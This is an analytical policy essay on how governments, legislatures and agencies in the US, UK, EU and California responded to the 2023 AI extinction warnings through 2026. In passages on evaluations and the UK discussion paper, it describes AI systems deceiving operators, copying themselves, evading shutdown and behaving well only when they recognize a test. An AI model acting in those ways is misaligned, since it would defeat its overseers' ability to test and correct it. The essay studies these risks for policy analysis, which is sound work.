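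Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the intervention amounted in practice to the licensing system that Trump had disclaimed. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request.

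For those 19 days a government used state power to hold back a leading company's best models, which the March letter had asked for only as a last resort. But the letter concerned training at all companies, whereas the Commerce Department stopped the use of one company's finished systems. Export controls are also poorly suited to protecting humanity, because they exist to keep technology from foreigners and would do nothing about a system that escaped its developers' control inside the United States.

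On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?*, a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the title is not evidence that the accord was a response to the fears of 2023. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that by early December six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

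Altman had proposed independent audits to the Senate in 2023. Trump adopted them without the original reason for them. Two weeks before the accord, he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. He may have had private worries, but the measures can all be explained without such worries, most of them by foreign hackers and competition with China.

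The measures of 2026 are therefore better evidence of national securitization, with the United States as the referent object, than of delayed acceptance of the 2023 warnings. This is true even if some of the measures also make everyone safer.

### The four questions for political leaders

| | Still part of wider debate? | Threat accepted as existential? | Solution accepted? | New powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
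| Sunak, 2023 | Yes | Yes, as an unlikely possibility | Research, testing and a summit, but no pause or law | None |
| Biden, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Reporting and testing, but no pause or licence | A duty to report, under existing laws |
| Von der Leyen, 2023 | Yes | Yes, by quoting the statement | A law already proposed and a panel of experts | None |
| Trump, 2026 | Yes, apart from classified testing | No | Early access and audits | Control over some releases in practice |

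The second column is the hardest to fill in. Sunak and von der Leyen meet the standard because each presented extinction as a risk that governments should act on. Biden's case is less clear. He repeated the scientists' fear and included loss of control in his definition of a dangerous model, but he generally treated it as one danger among many.

No leader accepted the pause proposed in the March letter. All three 2023 leaderships did make AI a higher priority, which was the only request in the extinction statement, but they put much of their effort into getting their countries ahead in AI.

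As the last column shows, only Biden gained a new legal power over the companies in 2023, and it was a right to information. Trump's administration went further in 2026, while rejecting the claim that humanity was in danger. Among these leaders, stronger belief in the warnings did not go with stronger action. Sunak said the most about extinction but relied on voluntary cooperation, while the government that forced a company to withdraw its models did so to protect the nation.

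## Did legislatures accept the warnings?

Trump could revoke Biden's executive order in a day because Congress had never voted for it. A duty or licence usually needs a statute to outlast the leader who wanted it, so legislatures were the legal audience for the stronger remedies proposed in 2023. Congress could have created the licensing agency Sam Altman asked for, or imposed a moratorium. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, could together bind every company selling AI in Europe. California's legislature could regulate most of the leading American laboratories, which are based there. The British Parliament can pass almost any law, but ministers largely decide which bills get time for debate.

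The EU adopted rules for the largest models, and California's legislature passed two bills, one of which became law. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament passed a law to reduce the risk of extinction.

### Thirteen senators and a short list of harms

The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 was friendly. Thirteen senators questioned Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb.

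Legislators worried mostly about the near future. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Senator Hawley reads out the harms he had listed during the session: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour, manipulation of opinion and damage to free elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and moved on to the pause letter without anyone mentioning extinction. His office stressed elections and company liability in its summary, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

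John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to the extinction warning. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to "kill all of us". His other two hypotheses were that Congress did not understand AI and that it might regulate it badly anyway. Late in the hearing, Marcus remarked that they had hardly discussed long-term risk. Altman replied that the focus on current risks was appropriate, but that he also wanted time for the dangers of more capable systems. Since Altman, the main witness, did not press the threat, it is hard to fault the senators for neglecting it.

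The Center for AI Safety published its statement two weeks later, so the senators' silence about it was not a rejection. They did reject the pause proposed in the March letter. Blumenthal, the chair, said that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said nobody would pause because no institution existed to enforce it, though Congress could create one.

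A new agency had more support, but the reasons had little to do with human survival. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and planned to reintroduce a bill for a digital commission. He thought disinformation was perhaps the biggest threat. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" any regulator without enough money and scientists.

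### The doomsday forum

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought committee hearings were too slow for AI. In June 2023 he promised a series of "Insight Forums", and Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* lists "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among his topics. That autumn he, fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young hosted nine closed sessions. More than 150 experts took part.

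The eighth forum, on 6 December, covered the risk of extinction. Axios (2023) listed participants including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a trade-union official and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI, and that the policy methods of the past fifty years would not be enough. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023), who worked for a technology policy think tank, told the same senators that claims about developers playing God were misleading.

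Schumer took the subject seriously but discussed it calmly. In his opening remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he recalled the pause letter and asked what guardrails, "if any", the country needed and whether other countries would slow down if America did. He also asked the experts to avoid the usual analogies because, he said, most uses of AI were not as inherently dangerous as nuclear power or bioengineering. The Center for AI Safety had relied on a comparison of this kind.

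Yet at the end of the session, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer called alignment research "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems" and said the federal government should make sure it happened quickly. The most powerful member of the Senate had accepted the threat and proposed research as the remedy. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, he told reporters that the panel had been calmer than many of the experts who had spoken out.

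Rounds said the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them (Axios, *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). Before Christmas, Fortune (2023) quoted Schumer calling comprehensive bipartisan legislation "exceedingly ambitious".

### A roadmap without a law

On 15 May 2024 the four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page roadmap. It listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that had brought them together. The group's largest request was at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence.

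The senators asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then design a policy. They asked companies to test their systems and withhold any that failed industry standards, but did not propose making this compulsory. They wanted committees to work out when the government should require tests before release. They had also renamed the eighth forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

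The senators' most drastic idea was to have committees decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, perhaps following the rules for nuclear secrets. Classification would take AI further out of ordinary politics than a licensing agency would. But the referent object was the United States, so this was a step towards national securitization.

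Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024), in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, noted that the senators had not contemplated a comprehensive AI law. The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), thought such a law was unlikely in that Congress anyway. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reported some industry praise for the roadmap, including from IBM's chief executive. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, explained that critics disliked the roadmap's emphasis on innovation and its lack of detail.

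### Why Congress did not act

The senators did not divide by party over the danger or even the remedy. Lindsey Graham wanted a licensing agency, while Hawley, a fellow Republican, preferred lawsuits. Party mattered more to whether a bill could get enough votes. Republicans held the House, Democrats held the Senate, and most Senate bills need 60 votes out of 100. Schumer's group had no members from the House, so even a bill that all four senators supported would have been far from passing.

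Competition with China explains the hostility to a pause, and Altman himself had raised it as a danger of creating an agency. It is a less convincing reason not to require safety tests. Altman said OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so a law requiring tests would not necessarily have delayed the company much.

Industry's influence is harder to measure, because companies asked for regulation in public and could object to the details in private. Blumenthal had seen other industries favour rules "but not those rules". Several large technology companies wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Still, lobbyists need much less influence to stop a bill than to pass one.

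The best explanation is that few members of Congress felt any urgency, and most bills in Congress fail. Several senators brought up their failure to regulate social media, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, admitted that Congress had not passed a privacy law even when industry asked for one. Grieving parents campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but died in the House. A bill on AI risk, which most voters rarely mentioned, was unlikely to do better.

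Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law had identifiable victims and placed almost no burden on the developers of advanced models.

### Europe was already writing a law

European legislators already had a bill before them when the open letters of 2023 appeared. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) traces the AI Act from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the Council's position in December 2022 and Parliament's in June 2023. The original proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The Council's version added an article on general-purpose systems, so lawmakers were considering these systems before the March letter.

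In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act, from five political groups, replied to the letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a pause. They promised rules specifically for foundation models and asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene a summit. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but a further sign that the subject needed serious political attention.

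The twelve members were an audience that accepted part of a securitizing move. They wanted faster and broader regulation but did not accept the letter's description of the threat. This is unusually direct evidence of the letter's influence, though it was not their only reason, since they also said that the sudden spread of powerful AI had made them reconsider their work. In June, Parliament adopted a position with a new article on foundation models.

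### The fight over foundation models

Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, in talks with the Commission known as a *trilogue*. Negotiators were making progress on stricter rules for more powerful models until November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy objected. Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the objections to pressure from the countries' own AI companies and warned that they could endanger the whole Act. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with American ones.

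The three governments argued that the danger came from how people applied AI and not from "the technology itself", according to a paper quoted by TechInformed. Agence Europe reported that they wanted companies to follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with some leeway over sanctions. Their argument works well for biased hiring software, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it, but not for a model that might copy itself onto other computers, because that danger comes from the model's own abilities. Earlier that month, all three had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of such abilities.

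On 28 November the Spanish presidency of the Council circulated a compromise containing "only very limited obligations", according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The compromise presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it included a separate test based on the number of business users. Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) lowered the computing threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> and dropped the user test.

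That tenfold reduction determined whether the rule would apply to any model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 was well below the first threshold but at about twice the second. Hacker (2023), a law professor, still thought the limit was too high, because he knew of only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and one or two other models above it.

The final talks began on 6 December, and negotiators agreed on foundation models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

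*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company can argue that its own model is safe enough to be exempt from the rules. But the Act does let the Commission fine a company and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

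### From extinction to systemic risk

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers damage to people's health, security or basic rights, and to "the society as a whole". The definition does not mention human survival, so a legislator could vote for it while thinking only of disinformation and cyber-attacks.

The fear of losing control does appear in the recitals, the explanatory passages before a European law's binding articles. The draft of 6 December lists weapons, cyber-attacks, discrimination and disinformation, together with models that make copies of themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The drafters credited the list to international approaches. The phrase about control is also in the Bletchley Declaration, and much of the rest closely follows a code of conduct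 that the G7 countries published on 30 October, which repeated items from the promises AI companies had made at the White House in July.

The extinction warnings therefore probably affected the text indirectly, through governments and companies that had already softened them. In the Act, loss of control was one risk on a long list. The widest disaster in the draft recital was a chain reaction that might affect "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community. The warnings had more effect on which risks the drafters named than on whether Europe regulated large models, since Parliament had voted for such rules months before the summit.

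The Act's emphasis on general-purpose models also left a gap. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a protein-design model that might make biological weapons easier to develop. The Act seems not to cover this model, partly because its wording is ambiguous and partly because the Commission's non-binding guidelines interpret "general-purpose" narrowly. Legislators concerned mainly with mass death would probably have included such specialized models, as Biden did with his lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

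### California's two bills

The Center for AI Safety proposed no remedy in its 2023 statement, but it later helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that did. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Bareis and colleagues call the bill's framing alarmist, quoting its concern with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They add that critics thought such bills distracted American politicians from present harms.

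Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities in late August. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, although Altman had asked Congress for stricter rules the year before and Congress had not acted.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. (Bareis and colleagues date the veto to August, when the bill passed.) Newsom objected that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts for advice.

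They recommended more transparency, and Wiener wrote a softer bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training, with the ability to shut the model down fully | Large developers must publish one |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
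| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation | Up to $1 million per violation |

The two bills are the nearest thing to an experiment in this history because they had the same author, went to the same governor, and addressed much the same threats, including weapons of mass destruction and AI acting outside human control. The biggest difference was in what they required companies to do. Newsom seems to have accepted both times that catastrophes were possible, and to have changed his answer because the remedy changed. This fits Salter's distinction between accepting a threat and accepting a proposed solution.

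The comparison between the two bills is imperfect because AI had advanced for another year, the experts' report gave Newsom political cover, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after giving the earlier bill only guarded support. Still, legislators had been ready to accept the stronger remedy in 2024. They could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but no California legislature had overridden a governor in more than forty years. In practice, Newsom was a second legal audience for the bill, and he rejected it.

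Neither bill used extinction as its measure of harm. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold gives regulators something they can measure and makes the law useful against disasters far smaller than the extinction the Center for AI Safety had warned of.

### No bill at Westminster

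British members of Parliament could discuss the warnings, but ministers never gave them a bill to vote on. In August 2023 the House of Commons technology committee listed an "existential challenge" among twelve problems that AI posed for governments. It urged Sunak to announce legislation that autumn, but he did not, for the reasons he gave at the Royal Society.

Britain's change of government in 2024 made little difference. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models and won a majority large enough to pass them, but no such bill followed. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the legislation, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

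In 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government over the use of copyrighted work to train AI models. The peers were defending musicians and writers, who had organized a campaign and could point to their losses. Nobody organized a comparable rebellion over the risk of extinction. Parliament was the audience that had to approve any AI law, but its own rules and customs let ministers avoid seeking that approval.

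### A ban, a leaked draft and a new Congress

In September 2026 Congress finally received a bill that resembled the Copenhagen School's model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December.

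The bill goes well beyond the six-month pause that Blumenthal and Booker rejected in 2023. But a member needs very little support to introduce a bill, and Congress has not passed this one. Casar's move to a narrower ban looks like an early attempt to find a remedy more members could accept.

Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, was circulating a much milder bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the law would override some state laws. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to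 rewrite it.

Requiring proof of imminence is a serious weakness if the danger is loss of control, because a system that deceives its developers may give no clear warning. Under Altman's licensing proposal, the company would instead have had to show that its model was safe. By 2026, a company that had helped warn of the danger was proposing to put most of the burden of proof on the government.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, after elections in which AI was a prominent issue. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, and *Transformer* considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before. Partisan disputes will be less likely to stall bills in either chamber, but Trump can still veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according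 to Bloomberg.

### The four questions for legislatures

AI remained part of wider political debate in every legislature. Members amended bills, companies lobbied against them, and debates about copyright and elections left less time to discuss catastrophe.

Only individual legislators accepted the threat as existential. Schumer did, and Sanders has gone further by calling for emergency measures. The European negotiators explicitly rejected the more alarming claims. The laws in Europe and California treat loss of control as one serious risk among several, and their definitions do not mention extinction.

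No legislature accepted a pause. Some American senators liked the idea of licensing but never voted on it. European lawmakers accepted compulsory testing, and California lawmakers accepted strict duties in 2024 and disclosure requirements in 2025.

The European Commission received the strongest new powers, including the power to take a dangerous model off the market. California's attorney general can seek penalties from companies that break SB 53. Congress and the British Parliament granted no new powers to prevent extinction, so both governments still depended on older laws and on what companies would agree to do.

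## What did government agencies do with the warnings?

Two small bodies with no power over AI companies did much of the practical work that followed the warnings. One was the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. The other was an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Their staff had to work out what tests, guidance, budgets and jobs should follow from a one-sentence warning about extinction.

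Salter would place these officials in the technocratic audience. Unlike voters or senators, they already had instructions from political leaders to act. A civil servant who doubted the extinction statement could not stop the government from responding to it, but could influence the content of the response.

### Why officials prefer what they can test

Officials have to stay within a mandate, as CATSA's executives found when Canada's auditors would not discuss expanding CATSA's. The Federation of American Scientists points out that NIST has no regulatory authority. Its staff can publish a safety test, but they cannot make a company take it or stop a company that fails. They could not have imposed the pause that the March letter called for, even if they had supported it.

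They also need something to measure. *Misalignment*, in which an AI system acts on its own in ways nobody intended, may be harder to test for than misuse by people, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). To test for misuse, a chemist can list the steps a poisoner would need help with, ask the model about each one and mark the answers. An evaluator testing for misalignment has to find out how a system would behave if it had a real opportunity to do harm, but a capable system might behave well only because it recognized the test.

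Another weakness of ability tests is that testers can confirm a danger more easily than they can rule one out. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into networks like that one, so a success establishes a lower bound on the model's ability. A failure is much weaker evidence, because somebody with better prompts or tools might get more out of the same model.

### Loss of control, with a disclaimer

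The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published a week before the Bletchley summit, explained the extinction argument. It described two ways people could lose control of AI. In one, organizations gradually hand over important decisions because machines make them better or more cheaply, until taking them back is no longer practical. In the other, AI systems actively try to increase their own influence. Such a system would need a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition might come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals the developers never intended.

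This account is much more specific than the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and it divides the danger into parts that researchers could study. The officials cited early signs of the relevant abilities, such as models that kept up lies in simple deception games. They judged these abilities still too weak to pose significant risks, and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

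According to a note at the front, the paper "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). Yet the introduction gives the government's opinion that AI risk needs more research. The conclusion also recommends research "regardless of likelihood"; research was the only remedy officials could recommend without deciding whether the threat was real.

The "overarching risk" in the paper was a "loss of trust in and trustworthiness of this technology", so the officials were worried about unreliable systems as well as nervous customers.

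The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, put "Not a statement of government policy" at the top of its companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. After consulting more than 50 experts, the office concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat, but that many experts thought one highly unlikely. It also noted that many of the people who predicted that human-level AI was near had a commercial interest in it. There was no agreed way to measure the most worrying abilities, which included self-improvement and evading shutdown.

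"We cannot rule it out" is a weak form of acceptance, since officials could write the same about many disasters. Sunak went further when he quoted the extinction statement in a speech the day after the discussion paper came out. He could tell the public that he took a warning seriously, while his officials had to describe a disagreement among experts in terms both sides would recognize.

### Hiring people who already agreed

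When Ian Hogarth took charge of the British taskforce in June 2023, the department that housed it had about 1,500 civil servants. Only one was a frontier AI researcher, and he had paused his PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that by September it had recruited researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI.

Several of the newcomers had close ties to the people issuing the warnings. The Center for AI Safety became an official partner, and some of the taskforce's researchers had worked there. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the advisory board, alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI".

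The government hired people who already took the danger seriously and gave them a budget, so it did not have to persuade a sceptical bureaucracy. Their concerns differed, though. One partner, Trail of Bits, specialized in cybersecurity, and the Collective Intelligence Project was to develop tests of AI's social effects.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised to move the discussion from the "speculative and philosophical" towards the "scientific and empirical". She used the word "existential" for the "upsides" of AI. The institute planned to test for four things:

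- abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, such as knowledge of chemical weapons
- effects on society, including bias and manipulation
- weaknesses in the safeguards that companies put on their models
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators, making copies of itself and adapting to attempts to intervene.

The last item shows how the translation worked. Nobody can run a test for human extinction, but a researcher can give a model access to a sealed-off network and see whether it can copy itself to another computer. The result is evidence about one step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction, but it does not show how likely extinction is.

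The government limited what the institute could do. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for companies' decisions to release their models. Because it needed no new legal powers, Parliament did not have to approve it. Donelan told the chair of a House of Lords committee about the change on the day it happened (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023).

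Ministers promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the AI Safety Institute could show it still needed the money. Staff numbers grew more slowly than planned. In February 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers, and it hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to its third progress report (AI Safety Institute, 2024). After its first year it had just over 30.

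### NIST's framework and its missing chapter

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, two months before the March letter. Congress had asked for it in a law that took effect in 2021, so it cannot have been a response to the warnings. The framework is voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI, and it has four functions: *govern* (decide who is responsible), *map* (identify where a system will be used and whom it might harm), *measure* (assess the risks), and *manage* (address the most serious risks first).

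In the framework, NIST recommended that if an AI system presents catastrophic risks, its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage those risks. NIST had therefore recommended a sort of pause before the Future of Life Institute did, but that pause would apply to one system at a time, and the organization that owned the system would judge whether the risk was acceptable.

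The American AI Safety Institute became part of NIST after the Bletchley summit. In March 2024 Congress gave it up to $10 million, less than a tenth of the British taskforce's initial £100 million, and cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%. The *Washington Post* reported that month that NIST's staff were coping with leaking roofs and mould. The institute made up for some of the shortfall by working with outsiders, including a consortium of more than 200 organizations.

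The US AI Safety Institute's first major draft guidance, published in July 2024, dealt with people misusing powerful models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* welcomed the draft but asked for further guidance on accidents and misalignment, and warned that testing could create a false sense of security. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) also asked for guidance on risks other than misuse but, unlike MIRI's comments, wanted the institute to protect the open release of models.

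Another NIST document from the same month helps explain the gap. It adapted the risk framework to generative AI and listed 12 risks, including information about weapons, invented facts and harmful bias. NIST included only risks for which evidence already existed, and explicitly left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That rule is sensible for a standards agency, but it excluded the extinction warnings almost by definition.

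### A disputed appointment

In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, announced that Paul Christiano would be the American institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had helped develop a widely used method of training chatbots with human feedback. He was also known for estimating a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people.

A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment, though no mass resignation followed. According to VentureBeat, they feared that Christiano's links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction, would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources. Ars Technica repeated the report in April, but attributed it to VentureBeat and did not independently confirm it.

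In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties raised similar doubts in a letter to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and had not faced enough criticism from other experts.

If VentureBeat's sources were right, the objection was partly about professional standards. NIST's reputation depends on measurements that rival companies and hostile politicians can all trust. A scientist there might have accepted that AI was dangerous and still objected to a colleague known for an estimate nobody could check. The evidence is too thin to show how many staff felt this way. Raimondo could appoint Christiano without their consent, so they were neither a legal audience nor a political one.

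### Acceptance, dilution or rejection?

One way to judge an agency's work is to ask whether it would still make sense if AI could never cause extinction. Testing whether a chatbot helps people make nerve gas would still make sense, because even a single attack would be bad enough to justify the test. So would testing for bias or fraud. Officials could do all this work enthusiastically without believing the Center for AI Safety's claim about extinction.

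A test of whether a model can copy itself and resist correction is harder to explain in that way. It has some value for ordinary cybersecurity, but the main reason to group it with deception under "loss of control" is that people might be unable to stop an AI system. The British institute therefore adopted part of the existential argument along with the task, while NIST's 2024 guidance adopted mostly the task.

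Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would call both approaches risk-based, since the agencies recommended precautions rather than exceptional measures. Supporters of the warnings could fairly say the agencies diluted them, since a danger the warnings had placed alongside nuclear war became one item on a list of evaluations. They could also say that any government that believed the warnings would have had to start with such a list.

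The British institute came closer to suspending judgement on the warnings than to accepting or rejecting them. Its staff treated loss of control as a hypothesis and looked for evidence. This was reasonable as long as nobody mistook a lack of evidence for evidence of safety. That mistake was easy to make because negative results were weak evidence, and it was especially easy for ministers who wanted good news.

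### New names

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", but his department said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. The department's examples of serious risks, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, included chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office (SecurityInformed, 2025).

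The change moved the institute further from the critics of the extinction warnings than from the people who had issued them. AI ethics researchers had feared that talk of extinction would push discrimination off the agenda, and the institute dropped bias as a focus but kept loss of control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. That December it reported that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, though it thought real attempts were unlikely to succeed.

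The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to be the AI industry's main contact in government, protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules and assess rival countries' systems. Its tests would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, which left little room for human extinction because nobody can demonstrate it in advance.

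The Trump administration inherited part of its emphasis on security from Biden's. In November 2024, the institute had formed a group with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others to test AI for national security risks. The new administration kept this work and dropped much of the rest. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework. It also called for more research on how to understand and control AI systems, so some of the technical concern about losing control remained after the administration dropped the word "safety".

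CAISI's best-known early report, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found the Chinese models less capable and easier to hijack. The findings were useful to anyone choosing a model, but the underlying concern was national competition and security rather than the survival of humanity.

### The institutes in 2026

The British institute has outlasted two prime ministers and the department that created it. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, split up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government considered the old department a rare example of a well-planned reorganization, but the move brought the AI Security Institute closer to the prime minister. In September its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security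 adviser to Burnham's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Much of the AI Security Institute's recent work concerns cybersecurity. For example, it found that two leading Chinese models with freely downloadable weights had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

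*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective. It credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and says ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But it warns that the institute's access to new models has been under threat, because that access depends on the companies' goodwill. Three years after Sunak's promise of priority access, the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model.

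In the United States, the most sensitive decisions have moved towards the intelligence agencies, though CAISI has kept a role. Under Trump's order of June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough for early government access. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Republican Senator Budd's office, treats the nation as the referent object. It supports cooperation between CAISI and the NSA because adversaries might steal American technology or sabotage American systems.

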